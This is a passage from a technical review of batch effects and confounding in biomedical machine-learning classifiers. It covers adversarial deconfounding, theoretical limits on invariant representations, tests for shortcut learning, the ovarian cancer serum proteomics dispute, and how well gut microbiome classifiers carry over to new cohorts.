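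AD-AE did slightly worse within the studies it was trained on and better on others, as one would expect if it had removed study signatures. But it was compared only with other autoencoders, so the test does not show whether it would beat a linear model trained directly on the genes. Receptor status is also one of the easier labels to predict across breast cancer studies.

Dincer and colleagues also used 672 brain tumours from TCGA, treating the patient's sex as the confounder. They trained a classifier to distinguish glioblastoma from lower-grade glioma in one sex and tested it in the other. AD-AE did best in both directions, although its encoder had seen profiles from both sexes. It also outperformed the ordinary autoencoder when the confounder was age, which standard ComBat cannot treat as a batch because it is continuous. Removing age is risky because glioblastoma is more common in older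 people, so a representation with no trace of age would lose some of the information that separates the two tumour types.

*Biologically relevant integration of transcriptomics profiles from cancer cell lines* describes MOBER, a later model that gives the sample's origin to the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs the profile. Reconstruction then depends less on z storing the origin. MOBER combines data from cell lines, tumours grown in mice and patients' tumours. These sources differ biologically as well as technically, and the adversary penalises both kinds of difference.

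### The limit when case shares differ

Suppose a representation has exactly the same distribution in batches A and B. Any classifier that uses only this representation must then label the same share p of samples positive in both. Suppose also that 90% of the samples in A and 10% of those in B are cases.

In batch A, missed cases lower the share of positives below 0.9 and false alarms raise it:

p = 0.9 − missed cases + false alarms

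Missed cases therefore exceed false alarms by 0.9 − p. The error rate is the sum of the two, so it is at least 0.9 − p. In batch B, by the same reasoning, false alarms exceed missed cases by p − 0.1, so the error rate is at least p − 0.1. Adding the two gives

error in A + error in B ≥ (0.9 − p) + (p − 0.1) = 0.8

whatever the value of p. If the batches are equally large, accuracy cannot exceed 60%. A confounder-only baseline would reach 90%. Even a perfect test for the disease violates the invariance requirement, because it labels 90% of A and 10% of B positive and so reveals the batch.

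*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this for any two groups, whose error rates must sum to at least the difference in their shares of positives. The paper is about fairness, where the groups might be defined by sex or race. The proof does not depend on the algorithm, so neither a larger network nor more data can lower this minimum. The minimum is lower when invariance is imperfect. If the share that the classifier labels positive is 30 percentage points higher in A than in B, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

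A more general bound comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*:

error in A + error in B ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Z))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. d(Y) is the distance between the label distributions of the two batches, and d(Z) is the distance between their representations. The bound applies when d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z). The proof relies on the facts that turning z into predictions cannot increase the distance between batches, and that the distance between predicted and true labels within a batch is at most the square root of the error rate in that batch.

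For shares of 90% and 10%, d(Y) is 0.73, so perfect invariance gives a minimum of 0.27. This is much weaker than 0.8, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. Its advantage is that it also covers partly invariant representations. If d(Z) is 0.3, the minimum falls to 0.09.

A counterexample from the same paper shows that equal case shares do not guarantee success either. Suppose a gene's readings fall between −1 and 0 in batch A, where samples above −0.5 are cases, and between 1 and 2 in batch B, where samples below 1.5 are cases. A classifier that labels every reading between −0.5 and 1.5 a case makes no errors. Adding 1 to every reading in A and subtracting 1 from every reading in B makes the two distributions match perfectly, but the cases are then in the upper half of A and the lower half of B. Any classifier that is right about a reading in one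 batch is now wrong about the same reading in the other, so its error rates in the two batches always sum to 1.

Zhao's team also trained a gradient-reversal network on one collection of handwritten digits and tested it on another with a different mix of digits. Accuracy on the second collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell. Accuracy on the training collection kept improving, so the training data alone would not have shown when to stop.

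### Matching within each class

The conflict arises because the adversary compares whole batches. If it compares cases only with cases and controls only with controls, it no longer penalises the encoder for differences in the proportion of cases. In the two-feature model, feature 1 averages 0.5 among cases in both batches, so the adversary doesn't penalise its use. Feature 2 differs between batches within each class, so its weight goes to zero, leaving the ideal classifier. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes this kind of matching for data whose label proportions differ.

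With within-class matching, a classifier has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in every batch, a property that *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) calls equalised odds. A perfect test has this property whatever the proportion of cases in each batch. With an imperfect test, the probability that a positive result is correct still depends on that proportion. At 80% sensitivity and specificity, a positive result is correct 97% of the time in batch A but only 31% in batch B.

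Within-class matching needs labels and both classes in every batch. If each batch has 100 samples, the adversary compares only 10 controls from A with 90 from B, so it can miss a sizeable difference. When class and batch are fully confounded, no class occurs in both batches, so there is nothing to compare. If a new study has no labels, they have to be estimated, and the estimates may be wrong. Matching can also remove biological differences. If one hospital's cases are mostly early cancers and another's are mostly late ones, the differences between stages look like a batch effect.

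### Alternatives to an adversary

Some methods replace the adversary with a direct measure of the difference between batches. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average similarity of samples within batches with the average similarity between batches. Deep CORAL matches only how the values in z vary together. Both avoid training two networks against each other, but if they make whole batches identical, the same 0.8 limit applies.

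Invariant risk minimisation allows the distributions to differ between batches, but it requires the same label predictor to be optimal in every batch. Suppose a reagent kit was used mainly for cases in one hospital and mainly for controls in another. The best weight for the kit's signature is positive in the first hospital and negative in the second, so the method excludes it. A gene that predicts the disease equally well in both can stay. Unequal proportions of cases cause trouble here too, because they change the probability of disease at any given reading. The analyst can first reweight the samples so that every hospital has the same proportion of cases.

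Worst-group training, or GroupDRO, minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. Its effect depends heavily on how the groups are defined. In the two-feature model, the pooled classifier has an error rate of 12% in each batch, so using the batches as groups changes nothing. If the groups combine batch and label, the worst ones are the cases from batch −1 and the controls from batch +1, where the classifier gets 90% of predictions wrong. Minimising the worst group's error then sets the weight of feature 2 to zero, and all four groups have an error rate of 31%. Because the rare groups largely determine the result, it becomes unreliable if they contain only a few samples.

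"Adversarial training" can also mean training on deliberately altered inputs. In *Group-Structured Adversarial Training*, Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) adapted that idea to batch effects by looking for the most damaging shift that applies to many samples at once, instead of altering each sample separately.

### Results on studies left out of training

Recent evidence is strongest for the microbiome. *Processing-bias correction with DEBIAS-M* (Austin, Brown Kav and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns one multiplier for each microbe in each study, along with a single label predictor for all studies. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises differences between the studies' average profiles, without using an adversary.

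Suppose a sample contains 50% of microbe A, 30% of B and 20% of C, but the extraction kit recovers A only half as well as the others. The measured shares are 33%, 40% and 27%. Multiplying A by 2 and rescaling the total to 100% restores the original shares. Because DEBIAS-M corrects by multiplication, a zero stays zero, so it cannot create the kind of nonzero values for absent microbes that appeared in the retracted tumour microbiome study.

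GDmicro (Liao, Shang and Sun, 2023) works in two stages. A network first learns a representation by reducing the label loss plus λ times the maximum mean discrepancy between the training studies and the test study. GDmicro then links each sample to the five most similar ones, and a second network classifies each sample from its own microbes and those of its neighbours.

*CRC-TrustBench* (Zhang, Cidan and colleagues, 2026) compared colorectal cancer classifiers, including Deep CORAL, GroupDRO and the decision-tree program LightGBM, on 1,953 samples from 15 studies.

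The table gives AUCs on left-out studies. The DEBIAS-M figures are medians from Austin, Brown Kav and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same title.

| Method and disease | AUC | Comparison | Test study's profiles used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBIAS-M, HIV | 0.70 | 0.50, uncorrected logistic regression | Yes, without labels |
| DEBIAS-M, colorectal cancer | 0.76 | 0.58, uncorrected logistic regression | Yes, without labels |
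| GDmicro, colorectal cancer, French study | 0.92 | 0.84, best competing tool | Yes, without labels |
| GDmicro, bowel inflammation, British study | 0.95 | 0.78, best competing tool | Yes, without labels |
| Deep CORAL, colorectal cancer | 0.812 | 0.827, LightGBM | No |
| GroupDRO, colorectal cancer | 0.806 | 0.827, LightGBM | No |

DEBIAS-M clearly improved on its baseline, but that baseline was logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, a weak choice because it tends to overfit when there are many microbes. LightGBM scored 0.827 for colorectal cancer without any batch correction, well above DEBIAS-M's 0.76, although the two figures come from different collections of samples. There is better evidence for DEBIAS-M in precancerous changes of the cervix, where Austin and colleagues also tried a tuned random forest. Applying DEBIAS-M first raised the forest's median AUC from 0.52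 to 0.65.

The team also tested a stricter version that trains the whole model without the test study, then freezes the label predictor and uses the test study's unlabelled profiles only to estimate that study's multipliers. This version worked equally well, so DEBIAS-M does not need the test profiles while it learns to predict disease. It still needs a group of samples from each new laboratory, and in simulations it did better with batches of more than 24 samples.

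Part of GDmicro's advantage comes from processing many test samples together. When Liao and colleagues ran it on one patient at a time, accuracy fell, although its average AUC was still 4% above the next-best tool's. The single-patient result is the fairer one for a clinic, which would also have to repeat the training for each patient. The bowel inflammation result is less certain than 0.95 suggests, because the model was trained on only one study and the 94 British samples came from 50 people.

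The methods in CRC-TrustBench had no access to the test study, and they gained little or nothing over a plain neural network. The plain network and GroupDRO both scored 0.806, and Deep CORAL scored 0.812. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such methods did not consistently outperform LightGBM. The contrast with DEBIAS-M and GDmicro may reflect different data and baselines, but their access to the new study's profiles is a plausible reason, because a model cannot learn how a laboratory distorts its readings from data that do not include that laboratory.

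### Batch signatures in foundation models

A foundation model offers a ready-made representation, or embedding. Pretraining on many hospitals' data did not make the embeddings insensitive to batch in the nine tissue-image models that Kömen and colleagues examined. A linear probe identified which of five sources had supplied a lung tumour, with over 90% accuracy for most models, and separated the two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly. Hospital also affected the distances between embeddings. A tumour patch from one hospital was about as far from tumour patches at the other as it was from normal tissue at its own. A classifier that relies on nearest neighbours would perform poorly with such embeddings.

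Models pretrained on gene expression need their own tests because their data carry signatures of extraction kits and sequencing machines rather than stains and scanners. The analyst freezes the model, computes embeddings for samples of the same tissue type and diagnosis from several studies, and trains a probe to identify the study. Repeating this with the original expression values shows how much of the study signature the model removed.

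A low probe score is not enough to justify using the model, because the embedding may have lost the disease signal along with the batch. The analyst should also train one disease classifier on the embeddings and another on the original genes, then compare them on a study left out of training. That study should also be absent from the pretraining data, which the analyst needs to check if the model was pretrained on public archives.

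### Why a failed adversary is weak evidence

Dincer's team based their claim that AD-AE had removed the study signature on two findings: the adversary performed at chance on validation samples, and the studies overlapped in two-dimensional plots. Both can happen while the signature is still present. The plots reduce 100 values to two, and the adversary's failure only shows that one network, at the end of one training run, could not predict the batch.

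One reason is that the adversary may be too simple. Suppose a value in z averages zero in both batches but has a standard deviation of 1 in batch A and 2 in batch B. An adversary that computes a weighted sum is right half the time, but a probe that uses the value's distance from zero is right 66% of the time. With 20 independent values like this, a probe that sums their squares is right 98% of the time, while the weighted sum remains at chance. AD-AE's adversary had two hidden layers, so it could have learned differences in spread, but it might have missed subtler patterns.

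The adversary also has to learn while the encoder keeps changing, so it may fail to predict batch even when a new classifier trained on the finished encoder's output can. The result also depends on the type of probe. In Kömen's data, standardising the stain colours weakened distance-based probes more than it weakened the linear probe.

For a sound check, the analyst therefore freezes the encoder after training and trains several new batch probes, at least one of them more flexible than the adversary, then tests them on held-out samples from the same batches. If case shares differ between batches, the analyst should run the probes separately on cases and controls. In the two-feature model, a probe can identify the batch from even the ideal representation 65% of the time across all samples, but only 50% within either class.

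Even if every probe fails to predict batch, the result applies only to the batches in the training data. An encoder trained on five studies has learned to suppress the differences among those five. A sixth laboratory with a different kit may shift the profiles in a direction that never varied during training, so the encoder has not been trained to ignore that shift.

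## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on batch

A batch probe shows whether batch can be predicted from the profiles, but a classifier may not use that signal. Other tests examine the classifier itself. The easiest use only its scores, others require retraining, and the most demanding require new laboratory work. All of these tests should use samples held out of training, because a flexible model can memorise its training samples.

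### Tests that need only the scores

The simplest test is to compute the AUC separately in every batch that holds both cases and controls. In the two-feature model, this lowers the AUC from 0.93 to 0.67. The estimates are rough when one class is small. With 90 cases and 10 controls, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.10. A recorded batch can also contain smaller batches. If a hospital is recorded as one batch but ran its cases on one plate and its controls on another, the AUC within that hospital still reflects the plate effect.

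Another test is to compare the scores of controls from different batches. None of the controls has the disease, so their scores should be similar across batches. In the two-feature model, they average 1.06 in batch +1 and −1.56 in batch −1, and the score identifies a control's batch with an AUC of 0.99. This comparison works even if every case came from one batch, as long as the controls came from at least two.

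A difference in scores between controls from different batches shows that batch affects the score, but not that the classifier learned to use batch in place of the label. A new reagent that changes the reading of a disease gene would also shift the scores of a classifier trained in a single laboratory. The direction of the difference helps distinguish these explanations, because a classifier that relies on batch gives higher scores to controls from batches that held mostly cases in the training data.

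*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduces the partial confounder test, a formal test that covers cases and controls together. Its null hypothesis is that score and batch are unrelated among samples with the same label. The analyst keeps the scores and labels fixed and shuffles the batch names many times, preserving the association between batch and label. For a case-control study, a simple version shuffles the names separately among cases and among controls. The P value is the share of shuffles in which batch explains at least as much of the variation in scores as it does in the real data.

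The test makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores, but it needs a good model of how the confounder depends on the label. It also works for continuous confounders such as age or storage time. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 samples, it detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 samples, the confounder had to explain about 12% for the test to detect it in 75–98% of simulations.

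Spisak applied the test to a classifier for autism, trained on brain scans of 866 people from many centres. Correcting the data with ComBat raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, but the predictions still depended on the centre (P = 0.009). Regressing each feature on centre and keeping the residuals gave the same AUC and left no detectable dependence on centre.

The full confounder test, a companion to the partial test, has the null hypothesis that score and label are unrelated among samples from the same batch. A small P value in the full test indicates that the classifier does more than recognise the batch, whereas a small P value in the partial test warns that the classifier may rely on batch.

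The partial confounder test can give a false warning if one hospital treats sicker patients. Suppose a sound classifier gives early cancers an average score of 1 and late cancers an average of 3. If half the cases at one hospital and 90% at another are early, the average scores for cases at the two hospitals are 2.0 and 1.2. In a large enough study, the test would detect that difference even though the classifier is measuring the disease. Repeating the test within each stage removes this false alarm, and so does testing the controls alone.

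### Shuffling labels within batches

Restricted permutation measures how well the same training procedure would do if batch were the only link between profiles and labels. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, describes the steps:

1. Divide the samples into a training set and a test set.
2. In each set, shuffle the labels among samples of the same batch, so that every batch keeps its number of cases.
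3. Retrain the classifier on the shuffled training labels and score it against the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat many times and compare the results with the score on the real labels.

The two-feature model has an accuracy of 0.88 both with the real labels and after shuffling, so the disease adds almost nothing to what batch already provides. In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, the shuffled AUC was close to 0.9, but the observed AUC was about 0.98, well above anything the shuffling produced. That classifier had therefore learned the disease as well as the confounder.

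In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a test for Parkinson's disease based on how people walked while carrying a smartphone. Most of the 989 patients were older than most of the 3,399 controls. The observed AUC was above 0.81, and shuffling labels within groups of the same sex and similar age gave about 0.7. The team rescaled the gap between the two to estimate an AUC of about 0.66 without confounding. When they matched patients and controls by age and sex, the shuffled AUC fell to 0.5, the value expected without confounding.

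A continuous confounder such as age or processing date must first be divided into groups that are not too broad. With two age groups, split at 58, the method missed much of the confounding, but four groups were enough.

A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, corrected the earlier interpretation. The shuffled score overstates the confounder's share whenever the disease really affects the measurements. For a feature X, label Y and confounder A, the average covariance between X and the shuffled label Y* is

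Cov(X, Y*) = Cov(X, A) × Cov(Y, A) / Var(A)

In the two-feature model, the covariance between label and batch is 0.8. The biological feature has a covariance of 0.5 with the label and therefore 0.4 with batch, simply because one batch has more cases. After shuffling, its covariance with the label is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so 64% of a purely biological association survives. The accuracies show the same problem:

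| Features in the classifier | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, labels shuffled within batches |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and batch | 88% | 88% |
| Biology alone | 69% | 62% |
| Biology alone, ten times as strong | 100% | 82% |

The last two classifiers use no batch signature, yet both still score well above 50% on shuffled labels. A classifier that detects the disease gives high scores to most samples in a batch full of cases, so it also agrees with many of the shuffled labels. A shuffled score above chance is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, and the corrected AUC of 0.66 for Parkinson's disease is probably too low. The gap between the real and shuffled scores is still a useful test of whether the classifier learned anything beyond batch. Chaibub Neto and colleagues now recommend detecting the shortcut itself by testing whether the classifier's scores are related to the confounder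 among people with the same label. The partial confounder test is based on the same idea.

Shuffling labels within a batch does nothing if every batch holds a single class, because all the labels in a batch are the same. With many such batches, the analyst can shuffle the labels of whole batches. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did this with repeated recordings of each child's movements, giving all of a child's recordings the same shuffled diagnosis. Recordings of the same child were in both the training and test sets, and the accuracy on shuffled labels confirmed that the classifier could succeed by recognising the child. An omics analyst can run the same test by giving all the samples on a plate the same shuffled label.

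### Features that cannot carry biology

A negative control is a feature that the disease cannot affect, such as an array's built-in control probes or synthetic RNA that the laboratory adds to every sample. If a model trained only on such features predicts the diagnosis, the laboratory must have handled cases and controls differently. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) reports an extreme example from retinal photographs. The images of diabetic eye disease came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, and all the others were 512 pixels wide. Image width alone correctly predicted whether diabetic eye disease was present in 11,221 of 11,223 images.

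A negative control must be independent of disease. The amount of DNA in a plasma sample is unsuitable because tumours can raise it. A negative control that fails to predict the diagnosis is only partly reassuring. RNA added in the laboratory, for example, cannot reflect anything that happened to the sample at the hospital.

### The serum proteomics dispute

The best-known use of negative controls involves a blood test for ovarian cancer. In *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) put serum on chips that bind some of its proteins, then used a laser to send charged molecules down a tube. Light molecules arrive sooner than heavy ones, so a molecule's flight time gives its mass-to-charge ratio (m/z). Each spectrum records the signal at about 15,200 m/z values.

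Researchers used a search algorithm to find five values that completely separated 50 women with ovarian cancer from 50 without it. They then tested the pattern on 116 other samples without telling the operators the diagnoses. The pattern correctly classified all 50 samples from women with cancer, including 18 at the earliest stage, and 63 of the 66 from women without it. The researchers concluded that the results justified testing the method for population screening.

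The group posted its spectra online and later added two more datasets. The second used the same blood samples on a different type of chip, and the third used 162 new cancer samples and 91 new controls. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes reanalysed all three in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (2004). In the third dataset, the signals at two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, separated all 253 samples perfectly. Both values lie in a region of instrument noise, and 2.79 is far too low for a protein or even a single amino acid. The difference at that value could not come from cancer, so the cancer and control samples must have been processed differently.

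The first dataset's 16 samples from women with benign disease had spectra like those in the second dataset, which suggests that the laboratory had changed its protocol, perhaps the type of chip, partway through. The 2002 classifier had put all 16 in a separate category, neither cancer nor healthy, and the team had counted these classifications as correct. Baggerly and colleagues also found that the pattern published for the second dataset did not separate cancers from controls in the third.

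They nevertheless wrote that they would probably have supported publication of the first dataset because it separated the groups so well. They also thought that its separate training and test sets should have been adequate to detect real differences. But a test set from the same experiment shares with the training set any difference in how the laboratory processed cases and controls, and hiding the diagnoses from the operators does not remove a difference that is already there.

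The original team objected in a commentary, and Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) replied in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*. The team warned against interpreting m/z values outside the instrument's calibrated range. Baggerly's group replied that they had used this noise region only as a negative test, because no pattern should exist there. The team also wrote that they had mixed cases and controls at random on every chip, so the pattern could not be bias and might reflect poorly understood small molecules. But by December 2004, the team's website had a statement that the samples in the third dataset "were *not* randomized", so that the team could evaluate a robot.

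Zhu and colleagues chose 18 m/z values in the second dataset that separated cancers from controls perfectly in the third. Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values picked at random did almost as well, because the third dataset was so easy to separate. Of the 18 signals Zhu's group chose, 13 reversed direction between the datasets, so a signal that was higher in cancers in one was higher in controls in the other. According to *Signal in noise* (2005), by Baggerly's group, Zhu's group later reported that they had not performed the analysis as described.

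In a second reply, *Importance of communication between producers and consumers of publicly available experimental data*, Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005) argued that the field was in its infancy and had no standard procedures. They said outside analysts could have avoided inappropriate conclusions by talking to the people who had produced the data. MDedge's *Controversy Erupts Over Proteomics Studies* quotes Liotta and Petricoin as saying that they deliberately changed the process between datasets to study how the spectra would change. This is a reasonable explanation for patterns that failed to carry over between datasets, but it doesn't explain why instrument noise separated cases from controls within a single dataset.

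A later experiment on a more precise instrument had the same weakness. The team ran all the controls before all the cancers, and the machine began to break down on the third day. The team replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to have randomised the samples. But it had also reported 100% sensitivity and specificity, which is weak evidence that a classifier detects cancer when diagnosis and run order coincide. Peter Levine, head of the company developing the commercial test OvaCheck, told MDedge that the debate was "purely academic" and concerned outdated studies. OvaCheck was based on the 2002 work but used a different instrument and different signals. The company had not released any validation data.

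### Why a plausible gene list does not clear a model

Attribution methods divide a classifier's score among its features. For a linear model, a gene's contribution is its weight times the difference between its reading and its average. For decision trees and neural networks, methods such as SHAP estimate a similar quantity by comparing predictions with and without each feature. Researchers often rank genes by contribution, find that the top ones belong to known disease pathways, and take this as evidence that the model learned biology.

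The ranking can mislead when a batch signature is spread over many genes. Suppose that feature 2 in the two-feature model is the sum of 400 weakly shifted genes, as described earlier. The biological gene ranks first because its weight is 0.50, about 15 times the weight of 0.033 on each of the 400 genes. Yet the 400 together contribute 1.31 to the average score in batch +1, compared with 0.25 from the biological gene in a case.

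A better use of attribution is to add up each gene's contributions among controls, compare the totals between batches, and look at all the differences together. This can locate a shortcut that the score tests have already detected, especially one that involves a few strongly affected genes.

Batch may explain differences in gene expression even when the genes that drive the score are known disease genes. Tissue that waits before freezing runs short of oxygen, and its cells switch on stress and low-oxygen genes that are also active in many tumours. Blood cells left in a tube can change their expression of inflammatory genes. A pathway analysis would find "hypoxia" or "inflammation" whether disease or sample handling caused the change. Dawood and colleagues found that many of their breast cancer gene groups matched known processes such as oestrogen response and inflammation, but they still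 tested whether the groups predicted which hospital had contributed the sample.

### Removing samples or features and retraining

If the tests point to particular samples, the analyst can remove them, retrain the classifier and test it on data from elsewhere, as Wood's team did with the 42 early cancers in DELFI-Pro. Removing samples also shrinks the training set, so a fair comparison uses many classifiers, each retrained after removing the same number of randomly chosen samples of the same class. If removing the suspect samples lowers cross-validation accuracy more than removing random ones does, while accuracy on data from elsewhere holds or improves, the suspect samples probably helped the classifier learn a shortcut. The test works only if the problem is confined to samples that the analyst can identify.

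Removing suspect features is less reliable. If an analyst finds and deletes 200 of the 400 weakly shifted genes, the other 200 still identify the batch 92% of the time, down from 98%.

Subtracting a confounder's estimated effect from every feature can make confounding worse. *Confound-leakage* describes a random forest that used speech recordings to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and depression. They warn that this step can leak information about the confounders into the features, which would raise the AUC. A corrected model therefore needs the same tests as an uncorrected one.

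### Measuring the same samples twice

The most direct test of a laboratory effect is to measure the same samples in two batches and compare their scores. The patients and diagnoses are the same in both batches, so differences between hospitals' patients cannot explain a shift. In the two-feature model, moving a sample from batch −1 to batch +1 raises its score by an average of 2.62, more than five times the 0.50 increase from disease. Twenty samples are enough to detect this shift, since its standard error is then about 0.26.

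The replicates should include both cases and controls, with scores close to the threshold, where a shift would change the diagnosis. A single reference sample is less informative, although it works well for checking the instruments. *Evaluation of serum protein profiling* reports that a later multicentre project on prostate cancer began by measuring three peaks from one pooled serum on several laboratories' machines.

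Replicates reveal only differences that arise after the laboratory divides the sample, because both portions share whatever happened at the hospital. The portion measured second may also go through an extra round of freezing and thawing. Petricoin and colleagues found that their spectra stayed consistent only if the serum had been frozen and thawed no more than twice. To separate this effect from batch, the laboratory can thaw both portions the same number of times or rerun some samples in their original batch.

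### Matching the test to the suspected shortcut

The table lists the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Shortcut it can detect | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AUC within each batch | Signature of any recorded batch | Batches with mostly early, hard-to-detect cases |
| Scores of controls compared between batches | Batch offset in the score | Controls with other illnesses at one hospital |
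| Partial confounder test | Any recorded confounder, including age or date | A site that treats sicker patients |
| Attribution compared between batches | A few strongly affected features | A disease gene that varies with the hospitals' patients |
| Negative-control features | Different processing of cases and controls | A supposed control that the disease affects |
| Labels shuffled within batches | Accuracy that batch alone could supply | Real disease signal, when batches have different shares of cases |
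| Labels shuffled between whole batches | Recognition of batches that hold one class | Patients who resemble each other within a batch |
| Suspect samples removed, model retrained | A shortcut confined to those samples | Loss of training data or of an unusual type of case |
| Same samples measured in two batches | Laboratory differences after the sample is divided | Damage from extra freezing and thawing |

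## Gut microbiome classifiers across cohorts

Many research groups have published stool data on the same diseases, so researchers can train a classifier on some cohorts and test it on others. A cohort here is the patients and controls recruited for one study. Since 2019, large comparisons have routinely included this test. Colorectal cancer classifiers trained on several cohorts lose little accuracy in a new one, but classifiers for most diseases outside the gut do only slightly better than chance in a new cohort.

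### From stool to a table of bacteria

A laboratory extracts DNA from a stool sample and sequences it in one of two ways. 16S sequencing reads part of one gene that all bacteria carry in slightly different versions, which usually identifies a bacterium's genus. Shotgun sequencing reads fragments of all the DNA and can identify the species. Software removes poor-quality reads. In shotgun data, it also removes human reads, which can be mistaken for bacterial ones, as happened in the retracted tumour microbiome study. It then matches the remaining reads to reference sequences and counts them. The result is a table with one row per sample and one column per genus or species. Each entry is the share of the sample's bacteria that belongs to that genus or species.

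Cohorts can differ at every step, from sample storage to sequencing. Some extraction methods break open tough-walled bacteria better than others, and 16S studies that read different regions of the gene miss different bacteria. Jin, Morton and Bonneau (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the human gut microbiome uncovers shared and distinct microbial signatures*, pooled 18 studies that together had used at least five extraction kits and stored samples at −20°C or −80°C. *Integrating taxonomic, functional, and strain-level profiling of diverse microbial communities* treated two Italian cohorts as separate datasets because their DNA extraction differed, even though both came from the same paper.

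Participants also differ in diet and medication. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Gut Microbiome as an Independent Diagnostic Tool for 20 Diseases*, cite an Australian study in which food preferences accounted for most of the microbial differences between autistic children and their siblings. They also warn that common drugs, such as metformin for diabetes and proton pump inhibitors for stomach acid, can change the gut bacteria more than the disease does. Because patients in many countries take the same drugs, a classifier that detects metformin use could appear to detect diabetes even in a new cohort.

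### Twenty diseases

Li's team gathered 9,708 samples from 83 cohorts covering 20 diseases, with medians of 48 cases and 47 controls per cohort. They trained a lasso classifier on each cohort, then tested it by cross-validation within that cohort and on other cohorts with the same disease. The average AUC was 0.77 within cohorts and 0.64 across them. For intestinal diseases, the average fell only from 0.81 to 0.73, but for the other diseases it was about 0.54 in new cohorts. These losses remained even though the team had already adjusted the data for differences between cohorts with MMUPHin, a batch-correction program for microbiome data.

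Li and colleagues suggest that classifiers for intestinal diseases transfer better because these diseases directly change the bacteria's environment. Differences among the intestinal conditions fit this explanation. The average AUC in new cohorts was 0.79 for Crohn's disease and 0.74 for colorectal cancer, but only 0.59 for adenomas, the benign growths that can precede cancer, and 0.55 for irritable bowel syndrome, which does not visibly damage the bowel.

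A high score within a single cohort can be misleading. In one irritable bowel cohort, the cross-validated AUC was 0.97, but the median AUC was 0.46 when Li and colleagues used that cohort to train or test a model with another cohort. They suggest overfitting as the cause. It is at least as plausible that the original study collected or processed its cases and controls differently, because cross-validation should detect overfitting.

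Classifiers trained on shotgun data had an average AUC of 0.71 in new cohorts, compared with 0.56 for those trained on 16S data, but much of that gap arose because the shotgun and 16S datasets covered different diseases. For intestinal diseases, shotgun classifiers did better, probably because shotgun sequencing can distinguish species. For the other disease groups, the sequencing method made no clear difference.

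Training on all the other cohorts combined, instead of on one, raised the median AUC for nine of the 12 diseases with at least three cohorts, but the weaker classifiers were still not useful. With five training cohorts, the median AUC in the sixth was 0.60 for autism and 0.62 for Parkinson's disease. Li and colleagues extended a straight line through their results and estimated that reaching 0.70 would take about 1,600 training samples for autism and 2,400 for Parkinson's disease. These estimates may be too low, since accuracy usually rises more slowly as a training set grows. For colorectal cancer and Crohn's disease, about 40 samples drawn from several cohorts were enough for AUCs of 0.73 and 0.86.

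The bacteria associated with colorectal cancer were also more consistent across cohorts than those associated with autism. The same three genera were more abundant in patients in all seven shotgun cohorts for colorectal cancer. No genus was associated with autism in more than four of the six autism cohorts. Only *Collinsella* was associated with it in four, and it was more abundant in autistic people in three of those cohorts and in controls in the fourth.

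### Colorectal cancer

Two teams published the first rigorous cross-cohort tests of colorectal cancer classifiers on the same day in 2019. In *Metagenomic analysis of colorectal cancer datasets identifies cross-cohort microbial diagnostic signatures*, Thomas, Manghi and colleagues (2019) found that random forests trained on one dataset had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.86 on the others. When they held out each dataset in turn and trained on all the rest, the AUC averaged 0.84 across the six deeply sequenced datasets. Most of the improvement came from adding a second training dataset.

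Wirbel, Pyl and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of fecal metagenomes reveals global microbial signatures*, trained lasso classifiers on five studies from three continents. Leave-one-study-out AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. The lowest was for an American study whose freeze-dried samples had been stored for more than 25 years, and the other four were at least 0.83.

Wirbel's team also compared classifiers based on species with classifiers based on individual bacterial genes. In cross-validation within each study, the gene-based classifiers had AUCs of at least 0.96, compared with 0.69 to 0.92 for the species-based ones. When tested on other studies, however, the gene-based classifiers reached only 0.60 to 0.79. There are many more genes than species, so a gene-based model has many more ways to fit patterns peculiar to one study.

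The largest analysis so far is *Pooled analysis of 3,741 stool metagenomes from 18 cohorts* (Piccinno, Thompson and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen of the cohorts included both cases and controls.

| Training data | Average AUC for colorectal cancer |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, cross-validation | 0.87 |
| One other dataset | 0.72 |
| All other datasets | 0.85 |

Training on many cohorts recovered almost all the accuracy that models lost when trained on only one. Results for individual left-out datasets still ranged from 0.71 to 0.97.

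Much of the signal comes from bacteria that normally live in the mouth, such as *Fusobacterium nucleatum* and *Parvimonas micra*. A model restricted to mouth species had an average AUC of 0.83. However, proton pump inhibitors also increase mouth bacteria in the gut. If cancer patients take these drugs more often than controls in most countries, a classifier could detect drug use rather than cancer in every cohort.

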